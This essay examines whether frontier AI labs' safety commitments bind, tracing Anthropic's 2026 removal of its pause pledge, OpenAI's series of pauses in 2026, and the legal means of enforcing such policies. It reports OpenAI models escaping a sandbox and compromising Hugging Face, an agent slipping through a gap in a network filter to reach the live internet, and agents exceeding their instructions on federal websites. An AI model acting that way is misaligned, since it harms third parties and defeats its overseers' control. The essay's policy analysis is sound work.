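Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It also allowed six months between routine tests instead of three.

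The old policy had its main test in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on the next level of safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic says the policy spurred its work on these safeguards, which include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and considers the burden reasonable. It did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready. But earlier that month it had amended its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

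The pledge to pause disappeared on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Tests had left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were out before they ended.
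- Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth first.
- The safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company. RAND, for example, judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The first two reasons were at least partly new in 2026, but the third was not. Anthropic writes that it had recognised in 2023 that a single company probably could not carry out the strictest measures alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time the measures were needed. So the company made a promise that it already expected it could not keep alone, and withdrew it when the help did not come.

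Anthropic considered defining the next safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, and rejected this as against the spirit of the policy. Rejecting it was more honest than keeping a pledge that no longer meant anything. But its announcement does not discuss the other way to keep the promise, which was to leave the pledge in place and pause if the safeguards proved impossible.

Critics focused on that omission. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise that made the tests matter. Some said that employees had told them the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen careers because of it. Others objected that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything, and pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a stock market listing. Critics also complained that Anthropic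 treated political will as outside its control, even though its own public statements help to create it.

Defenders answered that a new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal, and that its purpose had always been to prepare the way for regulation. Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie paper offers some support for this, since it suggested that early voluntary commitments might include escape clauses in case a less careful developer was close to overtaking. But the 2023 policy contained only the emergency exception, and a company that meant to pause only if its rivals did too could have written that condition into the policy.

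The defenders' better argument is that the old pledge discouraged Anthropic from reporting test results honestly, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop until the safeguards became possible. Without the pledge, Anthropic could admit more, but its admissions would have weaker consequences.

### OpenAI's summer of pauses

The first stops of 2026 were unrelated to any named threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. While a small group of staff was using it, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI cut off access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

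A much more serious failure happened the same month. During testing, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely restart.

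Astra was a different model and was not involved in the breach. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with stricter security requirements and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards in place.

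OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest any of these companies has come to a gate working as written. When a test was inconclusive, OpenAI treated the result as positive and stopped some work. Nobody outside the company had yet shown that Astra was dangerous, and nothing forced OpenAI to announce it.

OpenAI promised in the framework to "halt further development", but some Astra training and evaluation that met the new requirements continued. The clause allows this because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had begun to set its stricter requirements within a day of reaching its conclusion. Read literally, the clause could therefore have required only a very short halt, and the pauses that followed were longer than the wording demanded.

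OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many Astra workloads also remained paused, and OpenAI was moving the safety work to the new environments first.

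OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach, the early signs about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the breach alone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The dates suggest that the breach mattered a good deal. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as the announcement implies, the pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. But the dates are not conclusive, because the company may already have seen worrying early results by then.

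OpenAI also adopted a rule for security alarms. When its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that set it off, but not other work. This rule is unusually cautious, because at most gates in this field work continues when there is doubt.

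Anthropic took the opposite position that August, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It relied on a 186-page risk report and considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its measures held (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). That is how an if-then policy ought to work if the safeguards are as good as the company believes, but outsiders had little way to check.

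### The September pause

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's controls failed again on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that decides which internet addresses a system may look up, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident showed that the assumption about access was false. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system again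 to look for others.

That is a more useful condition for resuming than "adequate safeguards", because an engineer can check whether an address filter has a gap. It is also narrower, because fixing one gap does not show that the next model cannot find another. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

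Condon links the pause to another disclosure. Hours before announcing the pause on 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. One group of agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, and another took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Neither case appears to have exposed private information. OpenAI attributes the pause to the training run, but the company was clearly under pressure from several sources that week.

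Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, counted from the incident on 20 September. If the wider pause began only on the day OpenAI announced it, it lasted about six days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI disclosed that it had tightened security and barred internet access. The public therefore learned of the restart three weeks late and had little chance to object.

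### Anthropic declares a threshold met

In an amended filing for its stock market listing, dated 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met a condition in its own policy, the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies to speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has already seen. Anthropic based its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up five days before the filing.

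The declaration did not lead to a pause. Anthropic's current policy requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. Anthropic would have had difficulty showing a clear lead while OpenAI and Google were selling models of similar strength, and it would also have had difficulty showing that every rival was careful.

The 2023 policy, which called for a pause until the next level's safeguards were in place, might have led to a very different result. The old levels do not match the new thresholds exactly, so it is uncertain whether the old pledge would have forced a stop in November 2026. But Anthropic removed that pledge eight and a half months before declaring that one of the most serious thresholds in its policy had been reached.

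The timing fits both the critics' suspicion that the company dropped the rule because it was about to take effect and the defenders' claim that a company admits more when the consequences are milder. A third explanation is that a company about to sell shares can be liable for leaving something important out of the document, and staying silent about a threshold days after METR's finding would have been awkward. Securities law may therefore have done more than the safety policy to prompt the announcement.

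In a separate step on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, until about 11 January, to gain time for security work. The policy's published terms did not require the delay, and the company could have relied on its August argument that its safeguards were enough.

### Required, chosen or forced by events

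| When | What stopped | What prompted it | Did an earlier commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July 2026 | Staff access to an OpenAI model for long tasks | Failures during internal use | No |
| July | OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | No |
| Probably early August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | The breach, early signs about Astra and fast progress | Unclear |
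| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security requirements | Test results | Yes |
| Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Too little evidence of good behaviour | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent reached the internet | Arguably, since Critical models need adequate safeguards during development |
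| From 30 November | Pretraining of Anthropic's latest model | The company's own decision | No |

Only one of these seven stops clearly followed from a written commitment. Observers also disagree on how many of them count. Fortune described the August stop as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, while Condon counted the September stop as the second halt in three months and dated the first to July.

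On a generous reading, flexible policies worked. The companies stopped for reasons that no threshold covered, such as a model that misbehaved only on long tasks or a gap in a network filter. A fixed list of thresholds written in 2023 would have included neither. The stops were also expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A less generous reader can reply that almost any company would shut down a system that had just broken into someone else's computers. Such a stop says little about its policy. Suppose 80 percent of companies with a serious commitment would pause after a breach, and so would 60 percent of companies without one. Someone who starts with an even chance that the commitment is serious should raise that to only 57 percent after seeing the pause. A pause on test results alone is more telling. If 60 percent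 of serious companies would take it and only 10 percent of the others, the same person should go to 86 percent. (These percentages are invented, but the difference in kind is real.)

By that standard, the Astra decision of 7 August is the best evidence that a commitment can bind. The evidence is weaker because the decision came weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI was already rebuilding its security and had people to reassure. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control, since no breach at Anthropic appears to have prompted it. But the delay was discretionary, so it shows what Anthropic was willing to do in December, and a different board or stronger competition could lead to a different choice.

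The record also partly supports the view that rules gave way. Anthropic dropped its pledge before reaching the condition. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in the same week that it disclosed the two-week pause, and the wording being replaced contains the industry's plainest promise to halt. OpenAI did apply the old framework to Astra in September, so it did not simply abandon the rule when it applied. What replaces the halt clause will matter more than the announcement of a rewrite.

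On balance, the companies have shown that they will stop for days or weeks, mostly after something has gone wrong, but not that they would stop for as long as it takes because a model is too capable, which was the purpose of the original commitments. The longest stop with a known end date lasted two weeks, and as of 5 December, Anthropic's six-week delay had begun less than a week earlier. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing parts of their work, but that "neither is stopping".

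### Who can make a company keep its word

A company's directors are the closest enforcers of its commitments. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive, and Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy. Either board can also agree to loosen the terms. A nonprofit also oversees OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that were meant to protect this oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than the agreements were meant to secure, and that it may lack the staff and access it needs. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

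Shareholders could press for more caution or less. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another told reporters that the company's warnings were credible. Shareholders who want more caution have a legal route, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the 30 November share price, that threshold was about 18,800 Anthropic shares. But they would probably lose a case about a missed pause, because the court will accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, as long as a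 sensible person could have approved it.

Securities law has larger penalties. A company that sells new shares is liable for important false statements in its registration document, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a breach of its safety policy, and the news later pushed its shares 5 percent below the offer price. Buyers who had paid $81 billion could claim about $4 billion, as much as the pause in the earlier example would have cost. This liability gives a company a strong reason to be truthful about a commitment, but not to keep it, because a company that openly drops a promise before selling shares has misled nobody. Any compensation also goes to investors, not to people harmed by the model.

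California's SB 53, the law most directly aimed at these policies, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. According to TensorFeed, it was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the seriousness of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. If a company's framework required a pause that cost $4 billion, the pause would cost as much as about 4,000 maximum fines.

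Anthropic's old pledge and OpenAI's halt clause were both in other documents, so the attorney general could not easily have fined Anthropic for dropping its pledge in February or OpenAI for continuing some Astra work in August.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that announced a pause and secretly kept training could therefore violate the law, even if the promise to pause appeared in a voluntary policy. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because they would often be the only people to know. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition is narrow. An agent that bypasses network restrictions without hurting anyone counts only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

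California does not appear to have fined any developer under the law so far, and the federal government has shown little interest in forcing a pause. In September, a day after OpenAI announced its second halt, Condon reported that President Trump had responded to calls for a slowdown by saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
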